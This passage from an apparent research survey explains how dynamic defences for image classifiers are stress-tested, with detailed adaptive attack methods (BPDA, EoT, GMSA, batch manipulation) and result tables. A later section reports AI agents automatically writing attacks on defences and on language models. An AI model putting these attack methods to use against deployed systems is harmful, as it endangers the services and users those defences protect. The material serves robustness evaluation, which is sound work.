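The approach that needs the least compute is a transfer attack from the base classifier that keeps the highest-loss perturbation for each image. To test SODEF this way, Croce and colleagues ran APGD with three losses and counted an image as non-robust if any of the resulting perturbations fooled the defence.

The base classifier does not always yield the most effective perturbations. Against Qian and colleagues' defence, perturbations from its base classifier worked less well than those from another adversarially trained network. The base classifier turned out to have masked gradients itself, with an accuracy of 65.40% under an older attack and 7.7% under APGD. Croce and colleagues therefore suggest trying several networks, such as those on RobustBench.

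Some recent tests of CLIP defences use only transfer attacks, which cannot search for adversarial examples that the defence itself creates. *ReACT-CLIP* runs all four of its attacks, including AutoAttack, on CLIP without the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls this the standard white-box setting and argues that it is realistic because attackers can download CLIP but do not know what a service has added to it.

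A decision-based attack can run on the complete defence, and one such attack, RayS, was enough to show that the anti-adversary layer adds no robustness to the AWP network. But these attacks are fairly weak, and they need thousands of queries, each of which reruns the defender's whole optimisation.

### Differentiating through every step

An attacker who wants the exact gradient can unroll the optimisation, which means treating its K steps as extra layers of the network. Suppose the defender minimises an objective h by plain gradient descent with step size α. Each step replaces xₖ with xₖ − α∇h(xₖ). The derivative of that step is I − αHₖ, where I is the identity matrix and Hₖ contains the second derivatives of h at xₖ. The derivative of the whole optimisation is the product of these matrices:

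dT/dx = (I − αH_{K−1}) · … · (I − αH₁) · (I − αH₀).

Long products like this are unstable. If each step halves a change in some direction, 40 steps shrink it to about a trillionth of its size, and the gradient disappears. If each step enlarges the change by half, 40 steps multiply it by about 11 million, and the gradient is accurate only for minute changes to the image.

Unrolling also takes a lot of memory, because the computer must store the intermediate results of every step until the backward pass uses them. An attacker can instead store only the images between steps and recompute the rest, but this takes extra passes.

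Unrolling can work well for short optimisations. It was enough to break Qian and colleagues' one-step defence. It also helped against a purifier by Yoon and colleagues (2021), which adds noise to the image and then uses a learned network to remove it in ten steps. Yoon and colleagues had approximated the gradient. Croce and colleagues instead computed it through the network and averaged it over many runs, which reduced accuracy from the reported 69.71% to 33.7%.

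For longer optimisations, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suggest searching only among images that the defence T leaves unchanged. The attacker writes the image as r(z), where r is a differentiable function chosen so that T(r(z)) = r(z), and then adjusts z. Because the optimisation doesn't change these images, the attacker can leave it out of the gradient.

### Replacing the backward pass

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is for defences whose true gradient is missing or useless. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if T were a simpler function. The usual substitute is the identity, on the assumption that T(x) stays close to x. This gives

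∇ₓ L(f(T(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = T(x).

Each step is less accurate than with a true gradient, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found it important to keep the real defence in the forward pass, because attacks that used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes were much weaker or failed completely.

The best substitute depends on the defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compared several substitutes. Thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, kept 18.5% accuracy when the attacker used the identity, but only 3.7% when the attacker used a small network trained to imitate the encoding. For a defence based on JPEG compression, which changes an image much less, the identity worked better, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared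 with 14.9% for the small network.

Against the anti-adversary layer, BPDA with the identity achieves nothing, because it produces the same misdirected gradient that AutoAttack already uses.

Croce and colleagues used a different approximation against a purifier by Shi and colleagues (2020), which adjusts an image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. The purifier passes through a series of images x₁, …, x_K. BPDA with the identity uses the gradient at the last one only, but Croce and colleagues averaged over the series:

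(1/K) · Σₖ ∇L(f(xₖ), y).

This pushes all the intermediate images towards misclassification. After 1,000 iterations, the purifier's accuracy was 3.7%, down from a reported 51.02%.

The earlier example with two values, a and b, shows why averaging can help. After both steps of the anti-adversary layer, the image is sensitive only to b, so an ordinary gradient attack never changes a. After the first step, the image is still sensitive to a, so an attack that averages the two gradients lowers both values, and a soon drops below zero, where the classifier is wrong.

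### Averaging over randomness

Against a random defence, the attacker can use Expectation over Transformation (EoT), as AutoAttack's "rand" version does. EoT averages the gradients from several runs to estimate the gradient of the average loss, which the attacker wants to raise.

The number of runs needed varies by defence. Croce and colleagues used four for Hedge Defense, 16 for Mao and colleagues' defence and 200 for Yoon and colleagues' purifier. The attack on SAFER showed that using too few runs can overstate robustness, so testers should keep adding runs until accuracy stops falling.

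EoT has begun to appear in tests of CLIP defences. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) adds a test with BPDA and EoT to its main evaluation. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) averages gradients over up to four runs and reports that its defence keeps its advantage. A test with more runs would show whether four are enough.

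A tester can also fix the random seed, which makes the defence deterministic. The attacker then has more information than a real one would, but the test shows how much of the measured robustness comes from randomness. Mao and colleagues' defence had an accuracy of 58.4% with EoT and 56.4% with a fixed seed, so randomness accounted for about two percentage points.

### The closed-loop control defence, step by step

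A defence by Chen and colleagues (2021) shows how much a simple gradient approximation can achieve. It corrects the network's internal activations rather than the image. Chen and colleagues assume that an attack's effect grows from layer to layer and pushes the activations away from the region occupied by those of clean images. They model this region with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. At inference time, the defence adds a correction uᵢ to the output of each layer i, chosen by gradient descent to bring the activations closer to the region.

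Chen and colleagues reported 50% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255, but only 11% at the usual 8/255. They did not try an adaptive attack because they thought it infeasible. They argued that the attacker would have to steer the corrections to zero and would need a gradient that is too difficult to compute. Croce and colleagues reject both arguments because the defence can fail with non-zero corrections and an attacker can approximate the gradient.

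No trained models were available, so Croce and colleagues trained a small network and added the defence, which gave 89.1% accuracy on clean images. They first repeated the original kind of test at 2/255, running 20 steps of PGD on the base classifier and transferring the resulting images to the defended network. The base classifier's accuracy was 0%, and the defended network's was 34.5%.

They then attacked the complete defence. The loss depends on the image x both directly and through the optimised corrections u*:

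dL/dx = ∂L/∂x + (∂L/∂u*) · (du*/dx).

Croce and colleagues dropped the second term, which requires differentiating through the optimisation. At each step of the attack, they computed the defence's corrections in full, then treated them as constants when taking the gradient of the final prediction.

With this gradient, 20 steps of PGD reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%. Replacing PGD with 100 iterations of APGD reduced it to 5.6%. Most of the drop therefore came from attacking the complete defence with an approximate gradient, and the stronger search algorithm added about four points. The defence needs five forward and four backward passes for each prediction, so 20 steps of PGD take only about 200 passes per image, about as many as APGD-CE takes on an undefended network.

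### Nine defences and their base classifiers

Croce and colleagues tested the closed-loop defence and eight others in a 2022 study. They gave the attacker full white-box access, including the weights of any extra networks and the details of the optimisation, but not the state of the random number generator. Most tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ε = 8/255. They compared each defence's robust accuracy with that of the base classifier alone.

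The table gives accuracy in per cent. The earlier figure for closed-loop control, 34.5%, comes from the repeated transfer test. AID-purifier, by Hwang and colleagues (2021), changes the image until a second network no longer classifies it as attacked.

| Defence | Attack used in 2022 | Earlier figure | 2022 figure | Base classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Transfer | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
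| Closed-loop control, ε = 2/255 | APGD, BPDA | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Hedge Defense | Transfer, BPDA, EoT | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Anti-adversary layer | RayS | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Shi and colleagues | APGD, averaged over iterates | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Qian and colleagues | APGD | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| AID-purifier | APGD, BPDA | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Mao and colleagues | APGD, BPDA, EoT | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
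| Yoon and colleagues | APGD, EoT | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

None of the five defences with a robust base classifier improved on it. The anti-adversary layer made no difference, and the other four did worse. Three of those four did worse by only one or two percentage points (10 to 20 images), so the evidence that these defences do harm is weaker than the evidence that they do not help.

The other four defences did improve on their base classifiers, which had little or no robustness. Yoon and colleagues' purifier gained the most, but its 33.7% is far below what adversarial training achieves with a single pass.

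No single attack worked best everywhere, and Croce and colleagues could not offer a standard test to replace AutoAttack. They recommend the following:

- Transfer high-loss perturbations from the base classifier and from other networks.
- Use score-based and decision-based attacks, such as Square Attack and RayS, to check that the defended classifier really is more robust than its base.
- Run APGD on the complete defence, with several losses and restarts.
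- If the gradients fail, try BPDA with different substitutes, including the intermediate images.
- If the defence is random, use EoT or fix the seed.
- Always design an attack for the particular defence, and expect it to be stronger than the non-adaptive ones.

Comparing adaptive attacks with ordinary transfer attacks is a useful check on published results. Mao et al. and Hwang et al. both tried adaptive attacks, but these were no stronger than transfer attacks, a sign that they needed more work.

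Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing but do not think the results refute the whole idea of optimising at inference time. They still think dynamic defences could bring significant gains, and they want researchers to weigh any gain against the computation it requires.

### Diagnosing a failed attack

When an attack fails, the tester needs to know whether the defence is robust or the attack is broken. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) automates part of this diagnosis with six checks.

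| Problem | How the program detects it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | Tiny random shifts change the loss by 10% or more on average | EoT |
| Lost success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned another image | Keep the best image |
| Unfinished search | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More or larger steps |
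| Failed transfer | The image fools the substitute model but not the defence | Attack the complete defence |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when it may change the image by any amount | Change the loss |

Lost successes were surprisingly common. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

The checks were tested on seven defences, using 100 images for each. Accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks, and at most 9% under the repaired ones. Researchers already knew that most of these evaluations were wrong, so the experiment shows that the checks can catch known mistakes, which is easier than finding new ones.

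The checks can also flag an evaluation that has little wrong with it. On an adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues, attacks without a limit failed on three or four of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues called the network's evaluation unreliable. But Yao and colleagues searched a large range of attacks on that network and lowered its accuracy only from AutoAttack's 59.53% to 59.51%.

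Pintor and colleagues warn that passing all six checks does not prove that a defence is robust. The two-value example would pass them all, because its gradient is non-zero and stable, the search converges, and an attack with no limit eventually succeeds. Yet the attack misses an adversarial example within the limit.

### Searching for an attack automatically

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which is mainly about attacks on language models, notes that the best way to break most image defences was for a person to write and run code specific to each one. Yao and colleagues tried to automate much of that work. Their program combines existing attacks, loss functions and changes to the network, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA to it.

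The program first looks for changes that make the network easier to attack. It then builds a sequence of attacks, choosing each one for the images on which the previous attacks failed. To save time, it tries 64 candidates on about 100 images, keeps the best quarter, and tests those on more images.

On ten of 24 defended models, the program's attacks succeeded on 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more images than AutoAttack. On the other 14, the results were similar, but the program's attacks were typically twice as fast. The largest difference was on a classifier that can reject suspicious inputs, where robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack and 26.87% under the program's sequence of eight attacks. Attacks that included a hand-designed one reduced it to 31.6%. On five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the program lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 points more than AutoAttack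 did, which supports the view that AutoAttack works well on static defences.

A search like this can only combine the attack components it is given. Yao and colleagues included BPDA and EoT in theirs but not, for example, gradient averaging over a purifier's intermediate images. They expect experts to keep inventing new kinds of attack.

### What AI agents can break

AI agents can, in principle, write new attack code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code for 75 defences and 1,000 images to attack for each. Real research code supplied 51 of the defences, and the other 24 were simplified versions from a self-study course. A defence counted as broken if its robust accuracy fell below half its clean accuracy.

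In the March 2025 version of the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences. It ran 31 of them correctly on an image and made 22 differentiable, but only 13 of those gradients were useful for a one-step attack. In one case, it replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that added up the pixels. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, Claude never found the right fix.

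By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues had reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the simplified ones, and that an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%, respectively.

The benchmark includes seven of the nine dynamic defences from the 2022 study, and the March results show only one of them, Shi and colleagues' purifier, as broken. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced its accuracy to 6.4%, close to the 3.7% that human experts had reached. The best agent left Qian and colleagues' defence with 64.4% accuracy, whereas the experts had reduced it to 12.6%. Carlini and colleagues caution that some of their implementations may be simplified, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

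A perfect score may also be impossible. The benchmark includes adversarially trained networks that probably keep more than half of their clean accuracy under attack, so no attack could break them by this definition.

These scores are old by the standards of AI agents. The public record of the runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since designed attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, and it proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for a new defence.

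### The cost of testing a slow defence

Computation limits all of these methods, because every attack step runs the defence at least once. Shi and colleagues' purifier needs 221 passes through the network for each prediction, so an attack with 1,000 iterations takes at least 221,000 passes per image, compared with about 200 for APGD-CE on an undefended classifier. Testing a slow defence with the same amount of computation as a fast one therefore means using a much weaker attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists uneven computational budgets among the common causes of biased robustness tests.

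Croce and colleagues also had to limit their computation. They designed their attack on Hedge Defense using five of the defence's 20 optimisation steps. To test Mao and colleagues' defence on a single graphics processor, they cut the batch size from 512 images to 50, which may have weakened the defence. When they gave the attack on AID-purifier more iterations and restarts on a dataset of house numbers, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 25.0%, so their other figures might also fall with more computation.

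The time limit can greatly affect the result. Yao and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with the k-winners-take-all defence at ε = 4/255. AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy, and their own search left 63.56% with its usual limit of three seconds per image for each attack. When they raised the limit to 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70%, but running the attacks took 38 hours instead of 100 minutes.

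Some of the most informative tests need much less compute. A transfer attack searches on the base classifier and runs the slow defence only to check the results. Treating the defender's corrections as constants, as in the closed-loop case, avoids differentiating through the optimisation. A real attacker may need only one image and can spend far longer on it than a tester, who has to attack hundreds or thousands to measure robust accuracy.

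## Does the defender gain by moving last?

Running an optimisation on every input lets the defender act after the attacker has submitted an image. Wang and colleagues see this as the main strength of a dynamic defence. The defence changes after each of the attacker's steps, so the attacker's latest gradient belongs to a model that has already been replaced. They call such a gradient "stale" and say the defender has a last-move advantage.

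The idea of a moving target is older, but it was meant for a different attack. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considered an attacker who submits ordinary images until the classifier makes a mistake, then submits that same image repeatedly. If the classifier has an error rate of 2%, the first mistake takes 50 tries on average, so an attacker with 10,000 tries could cause about 9,950 errors. Goodfellow proposed models that keep changing after deployment, so that an attacker can't exploit the same mistake indefinitely.

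### How dent works

Wang and colleagues' defence, dent, takes its name from defensive entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

H(p) = − Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Lowering the entropy makes the network more confident, and the defender can do this without knowing the true class.

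Dent mostly works on the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. For a signal h, such a layer outputs

γ · (h − μ)/σ + β.

In an ordinary trained network, the mean μ, the standard deviation σ, and the parameters γ and β are fixed at inference time. Dent can re-estimate μ and σ from the incoming batch, and it adjusts γ, β and the amount of blur on the images by gradient descent on the entropy.

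The basic version uses the same γ and β for all 128 images in a batch and takes 30 steps. A second version, dent+, gives each image its own γ and β and needs only six steps. Dent+ also takes the batch as a whole into account by minimising

average of H(pᵢ) − H(p̄),

where pᵢ is the prediction for image i and p̄ is the average prediction over the batch. The second term favours predictions that are spread evenly over the classes. This suits CIFAR-10, where a random batch contains roughly equal numbers of each class.

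Both versions of dent reset after each batch, so the same batch gets the same answers every time. Dent would therefore not stop the repeated mistakes that worried Goodfellow.

### Dent's results and its own adaptive attacks

Wang and colleagues added dent, without the blur, to several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and ran AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

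| Base classifier | Clean, alone | AutoAttack, alone | AutoAttack, dent | AutoAttack, dent+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.6 | 59.5 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| Wong and colleagues | 83.3 | 43.2 | 52.3 | 71.8 |
| Ding and colleagues | 88.0 | 41.4 | 47.6 | 64.4 |

The blur helped a network with no adversarial training, under attacks with a smaller limit of 1.5/255. A fixed blur raised accuracy under attack from 8.8% to 25.8%, but reduced clean accuracy from 95.6% to 86.2%. Adapting both the blur and the network for ten steps gave 45.4% under attack and 92.5% on clean images, but took 26 times the computation.

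Wang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. One, which they call "denying updates", runs AutoAttack on the network without dent and submits only the finished images to dent. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, under this attack and under direct attacks on each version. Dent did not use the blur in these tests.

| Attack computed on | Tested on | Ordinary network, ε = 1.5/255 | Adversarially trained network, ε = 8/255 |
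|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | Static network | 11.6 | 42.0 |
| Static network | Dent | 82.5 | 50.0 |
| Dent | Dent | 21.2 | 50.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that moving last is still an advantage, because images that fool the static network often fail against dent. But on the ordinary network, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 21.2% when AutoAttack could take dent's updates into account, so the attacker could still adapt to them. On the adversarially trained network, the two attacks did about equally well. The transfer figures may also be too high, because AutoAttack returns a clean image whenever it fails.

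The other adaptive attack mixes clean and attacked images so that the batch statistics look normal. In the extreme case, a batch contains one attacked image and 15 clean ones. With ten steps or fewer, dent's accuracy on the attacked images was still higher than the 43.8% that adversarial training achieved alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the clean images already have low entropy, so the attacked image largely determines the update.

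### Simulating the defender's move

Wang and colleagues point out that dent's update is deterministic given the input, the model and any earlier updates. They mention this to show that dent does not rely on random gradients, but it also means an attacker can compute the update in advance.

If the update Δ depends only on the image being classified, an attacker who has the weights and the code can run the defended classifier g on any candidate image before submitting it and get the same result the defender will. The defender moves last, but the attacker already knows what the move will be. Since g gives each image a fixed label, its adversarial examples are a fixed set, as they are for a static classifier.

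The attacker can also refresh a stale gradient by running the update on the current image and differentiating the updated model. The resulting direction is still approximate because it leaves out how Δ changes with the image. Croce and colleagues ignored the same kind of term when they attacked the closed-loop control defence, and the attack still worked. Stale gradients can make adversarial examples harder to find without removing any of them.

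### Minimax and maximin

In some games, moving last helps. Suppose an attacker can change an image in one of two ways, and the defender can classify it with one of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation 1 | wrong | right |
| Perturbation 2 | right | wrong |

If the defender has to choose a model first, the attacker picks the perturbation that fools it. If the attacker has to choose first, the defender can pick the model that gives the right answer. With L as the loss, y as the true class and x′ as the attacked image, the two versions of the game are

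minimax: min over F of [ max over x′ of L(F(x′), y) ],

maximin: max over x′ of [ min over F of L(F(x′), y) ].

The maximin value is never higher than the minimax value, so choosing later can help the defender and never hurts. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), who are not the group behind closed-loop control, use this comparison to study defences that learn from the test inputs. They show that the maximin value is zero if the set of models is flexible enough, because whatever inputs the attacker chooses, some model in the set labels them correctly.

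But the defender cannot tell which model that is without knowing the true class. In the table, a defender who receives an attacked image can see that A and B disagree, but not which of them is right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the game does not show that a good defence algorithm exists, since a real defender has only unlabelled inputs. Dent chooses its parameters by a published rule, such as minimising entropy. The attacker can search for the image on which that rule does worst, which brings the game back to minimax.

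Chen and colleagues also present a theorem in which learning from a single attacked input makes a large difference. The data form two overlapping clouds in a space with many dimensions, one for each class, and there are few training examples. They show that any static classifier is wrong under attack almost half the time. Their defender, by contrast, waits for the attacked input and does the following:

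1. It trains a linear classifier on part of the training data and sets the rest aside.
2. It adjusts this classifier in two ways, so that one version confidently puts the attacked input in the first class and the other confidently puts it in the second.
3. It tests both versions on the data it set aside and keeps the better one.

According to the theorem, this defender's error rate can be made as small as desired if the data have enough dimensions.

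The theorem is hard to reconcile with the argument about simulation. Once the training data are fixed, the procedure assigns a fixed label to every input, so it is a static classifier, and the limit on static classifiers should apply to it. The problem seems to be in the last step of the proof, which treats the attacked input as independent of the held-out data. But the paper's threat model gives the attacker all the training data, so the attacker could choose an input for which the wrong version does better in the final test. The theorem may still hold if the defender keeps the held-out data secret. The group's next paper on the subject does not include the theorem.

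The theory is more encouraging for whole batches, where the defender can use each input to learn about the others. Palumbo and colleagues cite a result by Montasser and colleagues (2021) on how many training examples are enough for robust learning. The known bound grows exponentially with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is, but only linearly when the defender has access to the test inputs. The linear bound assumes that some classifier in the set makes no errors at distance 2ε, twice the attacker's limit. Palumbo and colleagues reduce this distance to 2ε/3 by letting the classifier reject inputs, but their procedure may fail to find a suitable classifier even when one exists.

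### Attacking several versions of the model at once

An attacker who wants to fool an adapting model faces a circular problem, because the model changes in response to the attacker's images, and which images will fool it depends on how it has changed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) first tried a simple method called the fixed point attack. The attacker attacks the current model, lets the defence adapt to the resulting images, then attacks the adapted model. The attacker repeats this process and keeps the most successful set of images.

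These moves can repeat. In the example with two models, Perturbation 1 fools A, so the defence switches to B. The attacker then finds Perturbation 2, which fools B, and the defence switches back to A. The paper's stronger method, the Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA), attacks all the models from earlier rounds together, raising either their average loss or the lowest of their losses. In this example, it looks for a perturbation that fools both A and B.

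The choice of attack mattered greatly for a defence that trains a new network for each set of test images, so that the network's internal features for these images resemble those for the training images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 66.6% against AutoAttack images transferred from a static network, 54.0% against the fixed point attack, and 5.5% against GMSA.

A successful attack on dent needed much less. Chen and colleagues ran PGD 14 times on each image, using only the static network, and kept the result that made the network most confident in a wrong class. Dent tends to reinforce confident predictions, so it is unlikely to correct the prediction for such an image. The table shows the results for dent+ on Carmon and colleagues' network, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255. The static network's accuracy on these images was 57.3% under AutoAttack.

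| Attack | Accuracy with dent+ (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the defended network | 80.1 |
| AutoAttack on the static network, transferred | 61.7 |
| High-confidence PGD on the static network, transferred | 58.4 |
| GMSA | 58.5 |

An apparent gain of almost 23 points shrank to 1.1 points, or 11 images. Across the seven networks that Chen and colleagues tested, dent+ under the attack most effective against it scored between 0.6 points below and 2.4 points above the static network under AutoAttack. Even the small gains are uncertain because the comparison uses different attacks.

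The high-confidence attack never simulated dent's update or used a gradient from the adapted model, yet it did far better than AutoAttack did when attacking dent directly.

### A defence that keeps its changes

Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) keeps its changes to the network's weights from one input to the next, which makes it closer to Goodfellow's moving target. In *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020) first store the training images and adversarial versions of them, all with their correct labels. For each new input, RMC finds the 1,024 stored images with the most similar internal features, trains the network on them briefly, and classifies the input. It then trains the network on ordinary training images to correct any side effects before taking the next input.

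On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, RMC raised accuracy from 6.7% to 87.5% on PGD images computed against the original network. When Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows every earlier input and can attack the network in its latest state, RMC's accuracy fell to 14.9%.

They argue that such an attacker is unrealistic, because a public service receives inputs from other users that the attacker cannot see. They also tested an extended version, RMC+, which recomputes some of the stored adversarial images as the network changes. Its accuracy was 19% to 40% when the attacker's image came immediately after the last input the attacker knew about, and 41% to 52% when 50 other inputs came in between.

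Some of RMC's effect outlasts the input that caused it. Wu and colleagues turned off adaptation to the current image and gave the attacker full knowledge of the network's state. After 5,000 earlier inputs, accuracy was 26.2%, which is higher than the original network's 6.7% but well below what adversarial training achieves.

Chen and colleagues attacked RMC on a sequence of 1,000 images. Their attacker could not see the defender's random choices but could simulate the adaptation. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

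| Base classifier | Static, AutoAttack | RMC, transferred AutoAttack | RMC, fixed point attack | RMC, GMSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 94.2 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 44.3 | 77.9 | 40.8 | 39.6 |

With the ordinary network, RMC was slightly more accurate on the transferred AutoAttack images than on clean ones (93.1%). RMC's stored adversarial images came from attacks on the same original network, so the perturbations may have helped reveal the true class. GMSA removed this advantage. With the adversarially trained network, RMC was less robust than the static network, and five repeated runs gave a similar result.

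These experiments do not show whether other users' inputs protect RMC, because the attacker knew the whole sequence of inputs. If hidden traffic does protect it, the benefit comes from what the attacker doesn't know, and would shrink on a service with little traffic or one that the attacker could flood with inputs.

Slow adaptation gives little protection against someone attacking a single image. RMC takes about one second per image on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 40 seconds on ImageNet. GMSA used ten rounds and runs the defence only once per round, because the PGD steps within a round use saved copies of the network. Ten runs of the defence would take about ten seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three to seven minutes for an ImageNet image, plus the time for the PGD steps.

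### Secret randomness and other people's images

The simulation argument fails if the defender's move depends on something the attacker does not know. Chen and colleagues tested this by adversarially training a new network from scratch, with fresh random numbers, after the attacked images had arrived. The attacker, who knew the procedure, trained ten such networks and attacked them together. On CIFAR-10, the new network kept 54.1% accuracy, compared with 45.3% for a static network that the attacker could access directly.

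The gain probably comes from keeping the final weights secret. Chen and colleagues, who call the result somewhat surprising, describe retraining only on the original training data, so the defender learns nothing from the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues had already found that perturbations computed on a separately trained copy were much weaker than those computed on the target network itself. A network trained once and kept private might therefore do about as well, at least until an attacker learned enough about it through queries. Retraining for every batch would also take an enormous amount of computation.

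The other images in a batch can also act as a secret, because the attacker cannot calculate dent's update exactly if they come from other users. But an attacker who controls the batch can exploit this dependence. Chen and colleagues collected up to 256 attacked images at a time, sorted them by class, and sent them to dent+ in that order. On Carmon and colleagues' network, accuracy fell to 51.8%, compared with 57.3% for the static network. All seven networks were less accurate with dent+ than without it, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. This is probably because dent+ favours predictions spread evenly over the ten classes, which is wrong for a batch that contains only some of them.

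Attackers can also cause errors on other people's images. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) studies models that adapt to new data much as dent does, though usually to cope with natural changes such as bad weather. The attacker adds malicious images to a batch so that the adapted model misclassifies someone else's unaltered image. A static network with fixed batch-normalisation statistics does not have this weakness, because it processes each image separately. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) propose estimating the batch statistics with medians, which are less sensitive than means to a few extreme values.

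Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, caution that studies may overstate this risk by giving the attacker too much power. They still found that images designed to have high entropy worked against methods that minimise entropy. A simple filter that ignores uncertain predictions can weaken this attack, so they also designed low-entropy images that push the model towards a wrong class.

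## Counter-perturbations that can change the predicted label

The anti-adversary layer pushes an image further into its predicted class, so it can rarely correct a wrong label. Other dynamic defences push the image away from its current prediction instead. Their designers expect attacked images to change label more easily than clean ones, so the same push should correct false labels and leave most true ones unchanged. Such a defence can remove some of the base classifier's adversarial examples, but an attacker who knows about the push can look for new ones that it creates.

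### Hedge Defense

Wu, Pan and colleagues proposed Hedge Defense in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as a Defense* (2021). It uses no pseudo-label. Instead, it raises the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all K classes:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of Σₖ −log pₖ(x + δ).

The search starts at a random point within the limit and takes 20 steps of PGD, each of size 4/255. It requires 21 forward and 20 backward passes per image and works with any base classifier.

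The reasoning, as Croce and colleagues summarise it, is that wrongly classified images have stronger gradients, so the counter-perturbation soon lowers the network's confidence in its first decision, while correctly classified images hardly change. Xing and colleagues describe the underlying observation as a smoother loss surface around the true class.

The gradient of the summed loss shows what the defence does to each class:

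Σₖ (K · pₖ − 1) ∇ₓ zₖ.

The factor in brackets is positive for classes with probability above the average, 1/K, and negative for the rest. Hedge Defense therefore tends to raise the logits of the more probable classes and lower the others. The anti-adversary layer supports only the most probable class, but Hedge Defense also supports the runner-up, which can then become the predicted label.

Suppose an attacked image has three classes. The false class has a logit of 1.2, the true class 1.0 and the third class −0.5, which gives probabilities of 50%, 41% and 9%. The first two probabilities are above one third, so the defence raises both logits. The attacker has already pushed the false class's logit up and the true class's down, so the true class's logit can probably be raised further. If it gains 1.2 while the false class's gains 0.3, the logits become 2.2 and 1.5, and the predicted label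 is correct. The false class's probability is now just under a third, so the defence lowers its logit in the remaining steps.

The same arithmetic can make a correct label wrong. Suppose the true class scores 1.2 and the false class scores 1.0, but the false class's score can rise more quickly. The defence then raises the false class's score above the true class's. This can only happen when the true class's lead is small, so only correctly classified images near a decision boundary are at risk.

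With two classes, at most one can score above average. Small steps therefore strengthen the class that already scores higher, as in the anti-adversary layer, and the label can change only if the random start or a large step crosses the decision boundary.

### Hedge Defense on three robust networks

Wu, Pan and colleagues tested their defence mainly with perturbations transferred from the base classifier, and reported gains of two to four points. They also tried an adaptive attack that did not account for the random start, and it slightly reduced the benefit on one network.

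Croce and colleagues had no official code, so they rebuilt the defence from the paper's description. They added it to three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, by Gowal and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion. They built their adaptive attack against the five-step version of the defence, which needs less compute. The attack ran APGD with BPDA and EoT towards each of five wrong classes for 50 iterations. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 images with ε = 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if both attacks fail on it.

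| Base classifier | Alone | With Hedge, transfer | With Hedge, adaptive | With Hedge, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |

In the transfer tests, Hedge Defense corrected many of the base classifier's adversarial examples. It corrected more for weaker networks, with gains of 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 points. But the adaptive attack found other images in the same balls that the defended network got wrong, enough to cancel the gains. The final differences are a loss of 2.0 points, no change, and a gain of 0.2 points, which is two images and less than the variation between runs.

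### How CLIP classifies

Hedge Defense was meant for networks that were already adversarially trained. Since 2025, most new defences of this kind have been for CLIP, which has had no such training and has almost no robustness of its own.

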